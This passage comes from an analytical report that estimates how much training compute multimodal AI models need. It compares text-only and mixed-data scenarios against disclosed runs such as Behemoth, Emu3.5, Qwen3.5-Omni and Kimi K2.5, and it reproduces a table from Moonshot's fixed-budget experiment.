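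The disagreement matters more with equal amounts. Khandelwal and colleagues' formula gives 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 3.3 times the text-only figure, and equal amounts are well outside the range of ratios that Wu and colleagues tested. The best direct evidence is the equal-token experiment in *Beyond Language Modeling*, which found little change in text performance. It used a model with 1.5 billion active parameters and about 9 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than 1/4,000 of the compute of the run considered here, so it only weakly supports the 4.4 × 10²⁵ figure at this scale.

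### Adding a video generator

All three scenarios mainly cover a model that takes in images, sound and video. Training a model to generate good video could take much more compute. Epoch AI estimates that Movie Gen, Meta's video generator, took slightly less than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. That is nearly half the compute of GPT-4's text run, and more than the 30% scenario adds to that run.

Epoch AI also judges that OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3 probably took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. It bases this on the quality of their videos and on the companies' computing resources, so it has no estimate of how far above 10²⁵ they are. Image generators take far less compute. Stable Diffusion 3 took less than 10²³ FLOP, and Epoch AI found no image generator that it believed had passed 10²⁵.

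If the developer added a separate generator that took as much compute to train as Movie Gen, the total for the ten-million-hour scenario would rise from 3.9 × 10²⁵ to about 4.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A single network might need less, because what it learned from video input could help it generate video. No disclosed run is large enough to test that.

### Do the scenarios resemble real runs?

Behemoth is a good match for the scenario with equal amounts, as it took 19% more compute, with nearly the same number of active parameters and slightly more tokens. At Behemoth's speed on 32,000 chips, that scenario would take 40 days and 31 million GPU-hours, the same as the H100 estimate at 40% MFU. This confirms that a company could do such a run at normal efficiency. But we can't learn much from it about the mixture, because Meta didn't disclose how many of Behemoth's 30 trillion tokens were text.

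*Emu3.5* provides a check on the video scenario. In its first training stage, 6.9 million hours of footage supplied 5.7 trillion tokens of frames and transcripts. At the same rate, ten million hours would supply 8.3 trillion tokens, about a fifth below the 10.4 trillion assumed here. BAAI used about a quarter as many frames as this scenario assumes, but up to four times as many tokens per frame.

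Alibaba's figures suggest that ten million hours is a lot of video for a model mainly meant to understand it. The company says Qwen3.5-Omni learned from more than 100 million hours of audio-visual content, which would be 104 trillion tokens at the rate in the video scenario. But its whole training mixture was only 4.3 trillion tokens, so most of those hours must have been sound, which Alibaba compresses to 6.25 tokens per second. At that rate, the model's 1.99 trillion sound tokens correspond to 88 million hours. Its 0.43 trillion video tokens would cover only about 1.7 million hours at one frame per second and 66 tokens per frame.

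The proportion of non-text data varies widely between developers, and even within one company. Xiaomi's mixed stage was 11% as long as the text stage for MiMo-V2.6-Pro and 85% as long for Flash. The proportion can also change during a run. Xue and colleagues at ByteDance describe a long-input training phase in which 35% of the samples were text, 55% were images and 10% were video. According to a leak, GPT-4's vision stage used 2 trillion tokens, about half as many as the 30% scenario adds.

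### What if the budget is fixed?

The strongest objection to these scenarios is that developers may not train on more tokens in total. A company that has 25,000 chips for 95 days will use them the whole time, whatever the data, so each image token replaces a text token and the compute stays almost the same.

Llama 4 fits this description in part. Behemoth's token count is nearly twice that of Llama 3.1 405B, a text model, but its compute is only 36% higher. Meta offset much of the increase in tokens by cutting the active parameters from 405 billion to 288 billion. Xiaomi seems to have saved compute by training its larger model on less mixed data. That model takes nearly three times as much compute per token as the smaller one, but it got 3 trillion tokens of mixed data, compared with 22 trillion for the smaller model. The mixed stage therefore took less compute for the larger model (7.6 ×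 10²³ FLOP) than for the smaller one (2.0 × 10²⁴).

Comparing two models can easily exaggerate the compute needed for vision. Kimi K2.5 added a second training stage to Kimi K2, which almost doubled the total compute from 3.0 × 10²⁴ to 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but most of the added tokens were text, including more code. If a tenth of them were visual, as in Moonshot's preferred recipe, the visual tokens took 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP, or 5% of K2.5's total. Moonshot might well have trained on the rest of the added tokens even for a model without vision.

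Moonshot also ran an experiment with a fixed budget. It compared three ways of adding images:

| When images start | Share of images after that | OCR score | Text knowledge | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the beginning | 10% | 65.7 | 45.5 | 24.8 |
| Halfway through | 20% | 64.1 | 43.9 | 24.0 |
| After 80% of training | 50% | 61.5 | 43.1 | 24.0 |

In each case images make up 10% of all the tokens, so the runs differ only in timing. Adding images early gave the best result in five of the six categories Moonshot tested, and was 0.1 points behind in the other, text reasoning. A developer can therefore improve a multimodal model without increasing the budget. But the comparison has no text-only run, so it doesn't measure how much the model lost by replacing a tenth of its text with images.

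The 2020 scaling law gives a rough estimate of how much the text loss would rise. With 13 trillion tokens in total and 30 other tokens for every 100 of text, the model would train on 10 trillion text tokens, 23% fewer than before. If loss changes with compute to the power of −0.05, the text loss rises by about 1.3%. With equal amounts of text and other data, the model trains on half as much text and the loss rises by 3.5%, slightly more than the published gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. These estimates assume that the other data neither helps nor harms performance on text. The real penalty could be smaller at first, because a developer could drop some of the repeated text and code in GPT-4's leaked recipe before cutting any unique data.

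Replacing text with images is therefore reasonable for a modest share of the training data, but not for a large one. A developer who starts from a finished language model can't make this trade, because the compute for the text is already spent. Every multimodal token then adds to the total compute, as does any text mixed in with it.
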